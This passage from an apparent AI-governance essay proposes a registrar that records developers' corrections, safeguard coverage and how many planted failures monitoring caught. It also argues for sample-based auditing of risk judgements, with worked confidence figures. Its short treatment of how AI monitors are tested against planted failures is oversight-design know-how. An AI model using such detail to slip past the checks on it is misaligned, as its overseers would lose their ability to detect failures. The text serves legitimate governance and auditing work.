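- every correction, with the dates on which the error began, someone noticed it and the public learned of it;
- for safeguards, the number of runs or exchanges they were supposed to cover, the number they did cover, and the share of planted failures that the monitoring caught.

Current reports leave gaps in the first item. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal AI models only when the company determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. An AI model that the company wrongly considered harmless could therefore be missing from the record. The registrar would need a list of all AI models above some level of training computation, so that inclusion did not depend on the developer's opinion of their danger.

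Some entries would have to stay confidential, since details of what an AI model can do might help attackers. The registrar could still publish the number of judgements, tests and misses.

Testing a random sample of judgements would be informative even on a modest budget. Suppose a developer has made 40 judgements and the registrar tests ten of them at random. If all ten prove right, the registrar can be 95% confident that there are no more than nine misses among the 40. Testing 20 without finding a miss would lower that limit to four.
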